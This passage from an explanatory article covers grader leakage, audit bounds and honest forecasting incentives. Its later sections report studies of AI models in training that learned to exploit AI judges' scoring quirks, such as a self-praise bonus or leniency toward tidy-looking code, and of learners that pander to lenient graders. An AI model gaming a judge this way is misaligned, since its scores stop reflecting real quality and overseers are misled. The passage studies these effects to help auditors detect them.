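Larger payments do help if they depend only on the reference label. Under the fixed-fee scheme, doubling the reward for matching the reference label halves the share of reference verdicts the company needs, from a quarter to an eighth.

### What an audit can conclude

To guarantee honesty in our example, the company has to know that the leakage is below 0.075. Statistical audits mostly supply lower bounds, so they are better at showing that the guarantee fails than that it holds. The classifier's finding of an influence of at least 0.15 would rule out the guarantee. A lower bound of 0.03 would not settle whether the guarantee holds, since the true leakage could be 0.03 or 0.30. The earlier pass-or-fail audit gave an upper limit of 0.044, which is low enough against a ghost reference that draws from the same two forecasts, but it covered only one project. For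 a broader guarantee, the company needs a limit built into the design.

High leakage doesn't prove that anyone gains from lying. Honesty is still more profitable than the lie with two of the three graders in the table, even with the support contract, although their leakage of 0.10 is above the acceptable level. The report may also influence a part of the label that doesn't affect the payment, but this protection can disappear if the company changes how it pays. Della Penna shows that for any leaky grader, there is a payment rule under which the honest margin falls by nearly the full payment range times the leakage, or more.

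An auditor can test more directly for a profitable lie by taking finished migrations and randomly giving the grader either the honest forecast or a false one. The auditor then calculates what the adviser would have earned from each, including the adviser's outside interest. If the false forecast would have earned more, the adviser has a reason to lie. If not, the test rules out only the lies tried, and even that depends on the auditor knowing what an honest adviser would have said.

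### Advisers that do not optimise

The theorem describes an adviser who knows how the grader behaves and chooses the report that earns the highest reward. A badly contaminated grader won't change the reports of an adviser who is always honest, though the scores will still be wrong. A careless adviser may submit false reports even when honest ones would earn the highest reward.

AI models in training fall in between, because they can exploit a weakness only after they come across it. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the researchers added a known bonus to an AI judge's score for features such as self-praise. The model they trained learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. The researchers suspect that in the other two settings, the model produced the rewarded feature too rarely to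 learn from the bonus.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested this idea with judges that had weaknesses of their own. In 12 training runs where a model exploited the judge, the weakness with the highest error rate was exploited first in only six. They correctly identified the first weakness in all 12 by multiplying each weakness's error rate by how often the model produced the relevant kind of answer before training. An auditor of a model in training should therefore measure what the model tends to write as well as how the judge reacts to it, since one model may easily find a weakness that another never does.

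Some learners adjust their forecasts to match the verdicts they see, without taking their own influence into account. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several kinds of these learners end up at or near forecasts that are accurate once published. If the grader moves a tenth of the way from 80% towards the forecast, such a learner settles on the honest 80%, even though 84% would score better on average.

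But if a lenient grader passes 90% of these projects whatever it reads, the same learner will settle on 90%, pandering to the grader without planning to. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) similarly notes that optimisation can exploit AI judges' leniency towards code that merely looks tidy, because the error is consistent. A company can produce the same effect without training anyone, by renewing the contracts of the advisers who score best. If some of them happen to be as optimistic as the grader is lenient, it will tend to keep them.
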